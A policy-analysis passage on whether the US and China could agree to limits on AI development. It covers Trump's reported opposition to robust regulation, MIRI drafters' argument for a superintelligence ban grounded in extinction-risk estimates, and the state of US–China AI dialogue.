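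The Trump administration rejects strong limits. Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026), though he also said that AI's bad elements need careful management. Earlier that month he had said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). The worry about falling behind has some basis, because a common ceiling would hold back the leader more than the follower, and nobody has yet shown that inspectors could catch a secret Chinese project. But it is a stronger argument against the United States stopping alone than against a limit that binds both countries.

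Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence answer that losing a lead matters little if the race may kill everyone. MIRI's drafters point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks far smaller than the 10 per cent chance of extinction from AI that many experts estimate. Their case depends on estimates that other experts reject, though those experts have no better way to measure the risk.

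No state has agreed to give up any AI capability. On MIRI's scale, the two leading states have not finished the first stage. They have talked at the highest level, and in September the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They have not announced any exchange of figures on their chips, which the drafters put in the first stage. Such an exchange would require each side to give up little except some secrecy.
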